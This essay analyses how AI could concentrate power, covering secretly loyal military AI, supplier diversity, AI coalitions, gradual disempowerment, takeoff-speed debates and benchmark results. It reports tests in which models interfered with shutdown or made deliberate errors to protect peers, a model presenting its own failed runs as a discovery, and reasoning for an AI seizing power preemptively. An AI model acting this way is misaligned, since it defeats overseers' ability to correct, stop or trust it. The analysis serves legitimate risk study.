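Systems from one supplier can also share unintentional flaws. If a single developer's AI designs most of an army's autonomous weapons, it may reuse the same software throughout, leaving most of them vulnerable to the same few flaws. Whoever found those flaws first could then disable or seize the weapons.

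#### How hard it is to leave

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how long such dependence lasts. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael calls relying on a single model a mistake. In September, more than six months after the designation, he said the move to other suppliers was about 90% complete. Toh and Mullins doubted in October that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, though some of the difficulties they cite were reported in March. Even by Michael's account, the change took far longer than a coup would.

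The Pentagon can also replace a language model and still depend on the company that owns the platform around it. The military runs many of its targeting operations on the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and AI models from several companies. Taxpayers funded Maven's development, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the United States and its allies. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to run and oversee such systems. They accept that this would cost more at first.

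Licensing AI to allies extends one supplier's reach across borders, but probably not to every great power. China, for example, is unlikely to run its army on American AI. A group using secretly loyal AI could therefore take control of an alliance more easily than the whole world.

#### Several suppliers

Buying military AI from several developers makes it harder for one person to compromise all of it. If each of three suppliers' systems independently have a 10% chance of carrying a secret loyalty, the chance that all three do is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does is 27%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if no single supplier's systems control enough force for a coup, and judging by past coups, a few battalions can be enough.

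The suppliers also have to be independent. Forethought points out that different weapons makers might all use the same developer's AI to design their products, which would defeat the purpose of having several. Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal developer, but it also weakens a developer's power to restrain the government, which can more easily drop a supplier that refuses its demands, as the Pentagon showed.

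#### Audits of training

Auditors who can examine a model's internal workings, training data and training code have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty than those who can only question the model. Forethought also recommends dividing training between teams, having several people review the code, and recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that others can detect changes. These measures have to bind senior executives, who have the most power to evade them.

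Audits work poorly when one developer is far ahead, because only that developer may understand its models well enough to check them. If auditors use the developer's AI, it could have the same secret loyalty they are looking for. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore advises governments to get their evaluation tools from independent sources. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information, which is one argument for the research transparency proposed in AI 2040.

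### AI systems from several developers acting together

Having several suppliers protects people only if their AI systems don't side with one another, and Kokotajlo thinks they might. In a reply to a reader of the *Review*, he describes powerful AI systems deciding to defect together and form a coalition in which they "call the shots instead of humans". He compares this to an ordinary coup or revolution.

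Such a coalition needs several things to go wrong at once. AI systems from different developers have to pursue aims that conflict with human interests, hold enough important positions between them, and coordinate without people noticing. Each system also has to expect to gain more by joining than by staying loyal. This could happen even if the developers stayed level throughout, much as rivalry among the colonial powers did little to protect the people they colonised.

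*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that AI systems might cooperate more easily than people because they could communicate very fast and might be able to inspect one another's workings instead of relying on promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems can collude even if their developers never intended it, because they may learn that collusion is profitable.

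Some evidence suggests that models protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. All of them sometimes misbehaved to protect themselves or another model, for example by making deliberate errors or interfering with a shutdown, although nobody had given them that goal. The researchers suggest, in Fortune (2026), that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Fortune adds that the models may be copying the way people protect one another. Protecting another model in a test is very different from planning a joint seizure of power, but it is a reason not to assume that AI systems from rival companies will be rivals themselves.

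AI systems with different aims would also have reasons to distrust one another. Sotala argues that this creates a different danger, because each may act early for fear that another will act first. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 60% chance in a year if no competitor acts before then, but there is a 90% chance that one will. Waiting leaves it with only a 6% chance (0.6 × 0.1), so it does better by acting now. Its attempt will probably fail, but even a failed attempt could kill millions of people if the system has a major strategic advantage.

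People might try to keep control by playing AI systems against each other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) warns that a single system with something to gain from seizing power could destabilise this arrangement. Friendly AI systems might not be able to stop it if attack is much easier than defence. Forethought's proposal for autonomous weapons would help by giving the weapons a remote off-switch that humans control and that works without the AI's cooperation. The switch would work against a coalition only if no AI system controlled it.

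### Losing influence when nobody takes over

AI systems could also end up running most institutions because people keep handing them more to do. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, observes that the incentive to give AI systems control grows as they make up more of the economy. In one of his examples, an AI system officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

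*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence this way without any AI system seeking power. No one would hold a decisive strategic advantage, and perhaps no one would have the power to reverse the process.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaced human labour, people would still vote and shop, but institutions would have less reason to do what they want. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

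If AI made the economy ten times larger while total wages stayed the same, the share of income paid as wages would fall from 60% to 6%. At first, people could still buy everything they buy now, but they would have much less say in what the economy produced. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy.

Competition makes the loss of human influence harder to prevent. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human soldiers may worry about one that uses robots. Competition among evenly matched developers could therefore keep any one of them from becoming dominant while speeding up that loss.

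Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this leaves out conflict. He argues that people who see their jobs and rights disappearing will organise, and that their resistance could slow or reverse the process. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens the problem but none that corrects it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion against it. Resistance seems most likely to work early, while strikes and elections still matter.

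Conflict could also help someone seize power. Forethought notes that social upheaval tends to make coups more likely, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less to fear from them. Keeping people in important military and government posts would make both a coup and a gradual loss of influence less likely. But it would also make these institutions slower and more expensive, which a government will find hard to accept if its rivals are automating theirs.

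## A path through competition: several developers stay close together

Competition between AI developers does little to protect a government from its own officials, but it might still stop any one of them from dominating the others. For that to happen, several developers would have to stay close together all the way from today's AI to superintelligence, even as faster progress made small gaps matter more.

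Christiano's picture of takeoff suggests how that could happen. The four-stage scenario below is an illustration based on his picture, and no one, including Christiano, has forecast its details. World output doubles in eight years, then in four, two and one, growing 16-fold in 15 years. Even the first doubling would be faster than any before it. In the list of past doublings in Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, the first took 1,000 years and the fastest took 15, ending in 1975. Growth has slowed since.

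### Four doublings

During the first doubling, output grows by about 9% a year. AI writes nearly all software and does much of the world's design, accounting and customer service, while people check the results. Seven developers are near the front, four of them American, two Chinese and one European. Cloud companies own most of the chips and rent them to anyone who can pay, and no developer controls more than 15% of the chips, roughly Google's share today. Developers sell access to nearly everything they make and hold back their newest models for only a month or two. When the leader finds a better training method, its rivals take about five months to catch up by hiring people who know the method, distilling the resulting model or working the method out themselves. The leader could slow them by selling less, but it needs the revenue to buy next year's chips.

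In the second stage, output grows by 19% a year. AI does most AI research, though people still decide what it works on, and robots do much of the work in warehouses and new factories. Training has become so expensive that two developers stop training their own models and build products on other companies' models. The Chinese developers now train on Chinese chips, while the others still rent chips from several competing cloud companies. Developers still sell their AI to businesses, but the leader discovers a way to make its research AI much more productive and keeps it secret.

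The leader doesn't get far ahead. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that if someone can raise a sum of money to build an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to build one that could merely transform it. The leader's rivals therefore already have very good research AI, which they paid for by selling very good products, and they find a similar method within three months. Meanwhile, the cloud companies have been renting more of their chips to the developers with the most to sell.

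By the third stage, growth has reached 41% a year. AI and robots can do most jobs, and factories build the machines for more factories. The factories are spread around the world because ore, land and electricity are. Manufacturers, utilities and governments own most of the chips, many of which are inside machines. Developers sell designs and the AI that runs production lines, but withhold hacking tools and their best research AI. The second developer is six weeks behind the first. Two of the five remaining developers then try to merge. Together they do 40% of the world's AI research, more than the 30% that Kokotajlo guessed would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. Their government blocks the merger because it doesn't want its army to depend on one supplier.

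In the last stage, output doubles in one year. One developer builds a superintelligence, a second follows three weeks later, and two more follow soon after. At least one of the four is in another country. Chip ownership is as dispersed as before. All four sell their AI within days of finishing it, except versions that can design weapons. Armies, banks and power companies use one developer's AI to check another's. The leader could design a new weapon during its three-week lead, but would need other people's factories to build it, and many of those run on its rivals' AI.

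| World output doubles in | AI capability doubles in | Second developer's lag | Leader's advantage | Advantage if the lag had stayed at 5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 years | 7 months | 5 months | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 years | 4 months | 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 2 years | 2 months | 6 weeks | 1.6 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 year | 1 month | 3 weeks | 1.6 times | 32 times |

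The seven-month doubling time in the first row matches past measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. The other capability figures are invented. If rivals always stayed five months behind, the leader would end up 32 times as capable as the next developer, and customers and factory owners would have little leverage over it. The scenario therefore depends on lags shrinking as progress speeds up. This has barely begun, as measured lags have mostly stayed at four to seven months so far, even as progress sped up.

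More encouragingly, the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* noted that more companies were at or near the frontier than a year before, even though training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars and developers were keeping more secrets. The speaker hadn't thought this was inevitable.

Fifteen years may also be too long. Davidson once gave a roughly 20% chance that it would take ten years or more to get from AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He stressed that his numbers were not robust.

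### Superhuman services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a version of this path in which no single AI system has to be a superintelligence. He argues that a large collection of services, which he calls comprehensive AI services, could come to do everything people do, and do it better. Each service gets a particular task, with limited resources and time, and returns a result. To design an aircraft, one service might propose wings, another simulate them and a third look for faults, while engineers choose between the results. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself or having aims beyond its current task.

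If developers sell these services to one another, a company that falls behind in chip design can rent a better chip designer from a competitor. Genewein and colleagues expect at least the work that today's AI can do to become a commodity, with interchangeable suppliers. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Unfortunately, much of what matters for dominance falls under an exception they make for contests between adversaries, such as cyber defence, where people may need the newest AI however cheap older AI gets.

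Drexler expected many specialised systems, but in 2026 companies mostly sell a few general models that can translate, program and do research. Customers do still give these models one task at a time. Even when ability is spread over many services, one company can own them all. Anthropic owned all 30,000 of the agents it had working at once in 2026. A company that owned the chips behind most of the world's services could cut off all its competitors on the same day.

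In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of them general, that pass work to one another. General ability might then have no single owner. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, others find the company's filings, extract the figures and analyse them, and the first agent combines the results. None of them could have written the report alone. Genewein and colleagues likewise list large collectives of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence.

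A patchwork protects against a dominant leader if different developers own the pieces, but people may not notice when it becomes dangerous. A network with nine of the ten skills needed for a harmful task may be harmless until somebody adds the tenth, and no company will have tested the combination. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to deal with one another in controlled markets, with records of what each agent did, reputations that agents can lose, and ways to halt activity that gets out of control. Whoever ran the largest of these markets would also have a lot of power, and could favour one developer's agents over another's.

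### Five companies and two endings

Competitors can also start behaving like a cartel. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The centre's *The future of AI* presents the same scenarios, including "Big AI", which has two endings.

In "Big AI", three American companies are roughly tied in 2025, with two more close behind, and researchers who change jobs spread each company's secrets. AI speeds up research by about half but can't yet do original science. In 2026, the leading American developer of open-weight models releases a disappointing agent. Under pressure from its investors, it agrees to keep its best models closed. After a wave of deepfakes made with open-weight models, the White House begins drafting restrictions on them. By early 2027, Chinese companies are short of chips and more than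 a year behind.

In the first ending, "The Agent Economy", the United States bans the open release of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The leading companies' training runs are about 100 times larger by the end of that year. Europe, by contrast, requires developers to release any publicly funded model. A European company, NimbusAI, trains a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. One American company carries out a threat to leave Europe, but the other four stay. By late 2028, customers who dislike the American companies can often switch to open agents that are only slightly worse.

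In the second ending, "Silicon Blackmail", an American order stops cloud companies from hosting the training of open-weight models above the same size. The United States claims that the order applies abroad and threatens tighter controls on chip exports. Europe responds by enforcing its technology laws more strictly, and two of the five companies suspend operations there. Rumours spread that the five have quietly divided up the world market. The remaining three hint that they might leave too, and Europe has no good replacement for them. The European Commission refuses to give in, and within weeks American companies begin pausing their services.

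Both endings have the same five leading companies, but they differ in whether Europe has an alternative to them. A ban on releasing models leaves Europe free to train its own, but a ban on hosting the training does not. The number of developers near the front is therefore a poor measure of competition. Competition depends more on whether those developers really compete for customers and whether anyone outside the group can train a model nearly as good.

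On that test, 2026 looks better than the "Big AI" scenario in one way, because Chinese models are only months behind and anyone can download many of the best ones. Customers who trust those models already have an alternative. But the American government has suspended access to two of Anthropic's models by directive. Several companies under one government could all fail their foreign customers at once, even if they compete fiercely. In the scenario, the companies also lose interest in raw capability and concentrate on products, which doesn't fit the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

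### Would growth come first?

The four-stage scenario assumes that AI transforms the economy well before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky doubts that regulators would allow this. In his debate with Christiano, he pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day but needed years to get permission to sell it. He added that planning rules would stop AI from building cheap houses, and that regulation accounted for most of the cost of aircraft. He thought a company might build AI that could both drive a car and end the world, and that the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. He expected economic growth to look ordinary until then.

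Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines could all be improved a lot, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse. He predicted that coding assistants would get better in small steps, and that AI companies and their suppliers would be investing trillions of dollars before takeoff. Anyone hoping to leap ahead would then have to outdo a huge industry. Both predictions have held up fairly well. Coding assistants went from nearly useless to writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, and Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud companies will invest over $1 trillion in 2027.

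Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about self-improvement. Yudkowsky again used the example of the first nuclear reactor, where a tiny change turned a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing, and suggested that a tiny improvement in AI might likewise make slow progress explosive. Christiano thought there would be warning, because any system able to improve itself explosively in a day would have had a predecessor that could do it in a month. But he accepted that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds.

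Even without an explosion, economic growth could come last simply because of arithmetic. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and hardly affect world output until it was about to transform everything. A reader's reply worked out when growth would appear early enough for a takeoff to count as slow. Suppose AI can do anything people do, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, the total rose from just over 1 to 2. A little ordinary growth would make that a full doubling before the one-year doubling began, so this just counts as a slow takeoff.

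If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. Over that year, total output goes from 1.125 to 2.25 times what people produce. In the four years before that, total output has grown by only about a quarter, and about half of that is ordinary growth of 3% a year. Effective compute already grows about tenfold a year. For growth to come in Christiano's order, with a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, something has to hold the growth of AI's economic output to around threefold a year or less.

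### Is world output the right measure?

Kokotajlo worries most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and he thinks they should watch for that rather than economic growth. Better AI would bring about both this point and faster growth, but with different delays, so either could come first. Similarly, by 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and other countries had little hope of reversing this. But world output only really began to speed up around 1850.

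A takeoff could pass Christiano's test after people had lost control. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a government takes over its country's major data centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to persuade officials that a few safeguards will keep it under control. It neutralises its opponents early, and world output then doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

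Christiano wasn't convinced when the two discussed this. He expects companies to develop AI products quickly enough to put them to work in the months or years before much better ones arrive. He has also proposed AI's own revenue as a sign that would appear earlier than a jump in world output. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI's annual revenue beforehand could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. If revenue reaches $100 billion with no takeoff, that rules out four of the six steps, and the odds should shift threefold towards a slow takeoff.

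One critic answered that believing in a fast takeoff doesn't commit anyone to a revenue forecast, just as conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays. That's fair, but a view compatible with any amount of revenue gains no support when revenue grows the way the rival view predicted.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, prefers to measure progress in physical technology. She imagines AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields would then make each year. This measure is closer to what a leader would need to build weapons and factories, but it would still leave out the advantage of a leader that relied on hacking or persuasion.

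### Proofs without growth

By late 2026, AI's abilities had grown much faster than its effect on the economy. It had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain problems. It had also shown that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues add that AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet output and employment looked close to normal, and growth was nowhere near the first stage's 9% a year.

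This is roughly what Yudkowsky's objection would predict, since proofs and programs need no permits, factories or retrained staff. The early part of a slow takeoff might also look like this. The order of events is more worrying. In the four-stage scenario, world output doubles once before AI takes over AI research, but Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development before growth had picked up. The AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, whereas a four-year doubling of output that began in January 2027 wouldn't finish until January 2031.

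Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks forecasters are reading too much into METR's assessment of Anthropic. The assessment covers only AI research, and an AI that was superhuman at that might still be delayed in other fields until someone collects the data to train it. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. If superhuman AI researchers need years to become superhuman at everything else, companies would have time to sell what they had, and rivals would have time to catch up. METR's assessment doesn't show how long that step would take.

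### Christiano's warning

Christiano has become much more alarmed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually, and reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of people irreversibly losing control very soon. In November, he opened a three-lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

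Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Paul Christiano put the odds of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and running the world, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about the next year alone. He put the chance of superintelligence at about one in three if nobody slows down, and said the risk of a takeover was more like 10% than 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

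These odds weaken the case for the path through competition. If superintelligence arrived within a year, followers would have little time to earn money from slightly weaker AI and spend it on keeping up. The odds don't strictly contradict a slow takeoff as Christiano defined it, because the economy might take years to respond to a superintelligence. He had also always allowed a substantial chance of a fast takeoff.

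The takeover Christiano describes could happen even if no developer is ahead. Several evenly matched developers could each lose control of their own systems, and he thinks no current approach to controlling a superintelligence has better than even odds of working. He also thinks competition makes it harder for developers to stop. If one held back a dangerous model, a rival such as China might steal it and carry on.

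He advises laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying of this work, "I think they should stop that right now." Followers could catch up during such a pause. But once the leader had good security and resumed work, the followers would have lost some of the leaks that had kept them close.

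### What close competition would still need

By the end of the transition, rivals would have to catch up within weeks, and hiring and distillation are probably too slow for that. Developers might have to license new methods to one another, or governments might have to limit how long a company can use a model internally before giving others access. Such a limit would also narrow the gap between the developers and everyone else.

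Chips would have to stay widely distributed, and customers would need at least one good supplier that the leading companies and their government couldn't shut down. Open-weight models can fill that role, but they bring their own dangers. In another scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, an American developer matches a rival's breakthrough within four months and releases its model with new safeguards. Researchers remove the safeguards without making the model worse, and criminals use the modified model to overwhelm shops, delivery networks and local governments with ransomware. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open release of large models. Nobody has gained a decisive advantage, but the bans remove the alternative that protected Europe in "The Agent Economy". Preserving it would require much better cyber defences before the models are released.

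Developers would also need time to make their AI safe, and close competition reduces that time. In the first stage of the four-stage scenario, the leader is five months ahead, so it can spend two extra months testing a new model and still be first. In the last stage it is only three weeks ahead. If it paused for two months while its nearest rival carried on, the rival's AI would end up about 2.5 times as capable as its own. A developer in that position could do the extra testing without falling behind only if its rivals had to run the same tests.

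## A path through slow adoption and physical limits

Even if one developer pulled far ahead in AI, the developer's power might grow slowly. A superhuman AI could design a factory in an afternoon, but people would still have to approve the factory, build it and find out whether the design worked. On this path, AI keeps improving while organisations, laboratories, factories and laws limit what anyone can do with it.

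Slow adoption and physical limits could prevent the leading developer from becoming dominant, as long as it can't get around them. Suppose AI capability doubles every two months and a follower is six months behind. The leader's AI is then eight times as capable (2^(6/2) = 8). But if factories, weapons and income double only every three years, a six-month lead in those is an advantage of only 12% (2^(6/36) ≈ 1.12).

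### "The Plateau"

In "The Plateau", one of the five scenarios that Özcan and colleagues published in July 2025, adoption is slow and AI also stops improving. Developers run out of good text to train on and turn to training by trial and error, with software that checks the answers, but models learn to pass the checks without mastering the task. Businesses need years to fit AI into complicated work, and investors lose patience.

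In the scenario, AI progress has nearly stopped by late 2026. Developers concentrate on shrinking their models until capable ones run on phones and laptops. The United States and China still distrust each other, but their defence analysts no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive military edge. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles one last time on a training run with five times the computing power used to train any public model.

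In the first ending, "A Bright Winter", the gamble fails. The new model is only slightly more reliable, AI shares crash, and many start-ups close or become consultancies. People keep using the AI tools that already exist, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool. Coding assistants, research tools and digital companions each have tens of millions of users, and free models keep prices low. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services defend themselves well.

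No developer dominates in this ending because the leader has hit a limit that followers can reach too. But superhuman AI never arrives, so the scenario postpones the dangerous transition without showing how to get through it. If a developer got past the limit in 2035, the size of its lead would matter as much as it does now.

In the second ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", the gamble succeeds. Rivals hire FrontierAI's researchers and learn how the company did it, and a company called OmniAI releases a similar model for anyone to download. OmniAI holds back the software that turns the model into a reliable agent, but volunteers soon write a replacement. Others remove the safeguards, which leads to the ransomware attacks and bans on open models described earlier. OmniAI urges everyone to improve their defences, but few people do. Attackers break into thousands of American servers, and the authorities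 cause billions of dollars of damage by shutting them down. Small businesses pay the makers of closed models for protection.

FrontierAI's lead disappears in four months because its method leaks. The scenario doesn't cover what the company could have done in those months if it had used the model to attack. Policymakers had dismissed the breakthrough as an isolated success, so they would have been badly placed to notice an attack.

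### What happened instead

AI kept improving in 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, up from a best score of about 159 in May. That gain of roughly 15 points in six months was about twice the earlier rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had scored 57% in the spring.

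Investment also continued. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. The general-purpose agents that disappoint everyone in "The Plateau" have improved too. On a test of computer use, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra scores about 73% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model scored 66% and took 75 minutes.

Two parts of the scenario hold even without the stall: capable models spread within months, and businesses take a long time to reorganise around them. The spread has not yet caused mayhem. Epoch AI's October data showed that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, although GLM-5.3 had been out for little more than a month by then.

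In "A Bright Winter", people have time to adapt and governments lose interest in an AI arms race because nothing much better is coming. If AI keeps improving, that calm will not last, and without it slow adoption has to keep any one developer from becoming dominant.

### Better AI, slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a version of this path in which AI's capabilities keep improving quickly, as they expect. They consider the technology transformative, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

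Kapoor and colleagues treat bottlenecks as something that society can change, and often should. In medicine, for example, some people expect a superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while others reply that faster drug discovery won't help much because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but want to know whether better testing methods or different regulation could make them faster.

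This view developed from Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" there means comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but did so through ordinary institutions. The argument never depended on AI being disappointing. When OpenAI's GPT-5 let many people down, some readers came round to the view for that reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told them in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they might have misunderstood it.

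If they are right about the pace, a leader can't turn better AI into economic or military power much faster than its own people and suppliers can change. Followers that reach the same AI a few months later will have missed only a few months of slow change. This is an inference from their view, which mainly concerns how society should adapt. The inference is weaker if the changes they want happen, because faster drug trials and more flexible institutions would let a leader use its advantage sooner.

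### Is AI good enough to do whole jobs?

AI could be slow to affect the economy for two reasons, which have very different consequences for whether one developer could become dominant. Organisations might be slow to use AI that can already do the work. Or AI might still fail at some essential part of most jobs, in which case adoption could speed up suddenly once AI could do that part.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting. That is a 16-fold increase in 13 months, so AI's ability to do paid work is improving quickly.

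A score of 41% doesn't mean that AI could replace 41% of freelancers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants, which is a large part of many jobs. A client would also have to check every result to find the 59% that fall short.

Epoch AI tested models on something closer to a job by giving them work that its own staff do. The October round used six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied the standards they would use for an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

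All of those results would have had to be revised or discarded. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. A reader of Hong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in early failures on the Remote Labor Index, of which about 46% were below professional standard and another 36% were incomplete or malformed.

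In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the newer models Epoch AI tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index. This suggests that two developers can look level on general tests even when one has much more useful AI. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

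The two findings are consistent because AI is improving very fast at pieces of work, but one bad piece can still make the whole result unusable. If a task has ten requirements and an AI meets each one independently with probability p, it meets all ten with probability p^10.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
| --- | --- |
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 98% | 82% |

Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how years of steady improvement could have little economic effect and then a large one within a short time. This has already happened with a simple chart-making task at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step of its daily work.

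Relying on slow adoption is a problem if organisations are slow because AI still makes mistakes. Better AI will then remove the delay, and the leader will have it first. Kapoor and colleagues' view requires much of the delay to remain even when the AI is good enough. Epoch AI reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, which is some evidence that individuals, at least, are eager to adopt it.

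### Waiting for the results of tests

Physical limits may be harder to remove than organisational ones. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Drug developers have to make a drug, test whether it is poisonous, try it on patients and watch for long-term effects, which takes years however good the idea was.

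Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sums up an AI system's effect on the world as

impact = I × K × C + K × C + C

I is its intelligence, K its relevant knowledge and C its control, meaning the actions it is able and allowed to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. A superintelligence with perfect intelligence, half the knowledge it needs and very little control (I = 1, K = 0.5, C = 0.1) has an impact of 0.2. A government with much less intelligence but far more control (I = 0.3, K = 0.5, C = 0.8) has an impact of 1.32. Luuk offers the formula to keep track of the three factors and doesn't claim that it predicts real quantities.

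He then simulated research. An agent has 100 possible discoveries to investigate, and in most versions these are mixed with 900 useless ideas. Some discoveries become testable only after the agent has made others. At each step the agent either picks the most valuable idea available or picks one at random. Intelligence is the probability that it picks the best one, which is 10% for an ordinary agent and 90% for a superintelligent one. Intelligence does not affect how long a test takes.

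A physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. In some versions, ten key discoveries also need approval, which makes their tests take 20 times as long if digital and five times as long if physical. Luuk ran every version 100 times and measured how long each agent took to make all the useful discoveries it could reach. His time units are abstract, so the table assumes a digital test takes an hour and a physical one about four days.

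| Type of research | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital, no approvals | 90 hours | 10.5 hours | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 hours | 51.5 hours | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no approvals | 365 days | 41 days | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approvals | 421 days | 77 days | 5.5 times |

Intelligence saves time by avoiding useless tests, so it matters less when most ideas are good. In a version with no useless ideas added and 70% of the discoveries already made, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast. If a share r of the available ideas would work, the expected speed-up at each step is

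(0.9 + 0.1 × r) / (0.1 + 0.9 × r)

This is 1.7 when half the ideas would work and 6.2 when one in 20 would. It can never exceed 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1).

Luuk emphasises that this ceiling holds however hard the problem is, but it depends on his assumption that the ordinary agent picks the best idea 10% of the time. If the agent does so only 0.9% of the time, the ceiling is 100, and the same physical research took more than six years instead of 41 days. Nobody knows which figure is closer to a human research team, so we can't tell from the simulation how much faster a superintelligence would be. The simulation does show why physical research would still take weeks when digital research took hours.

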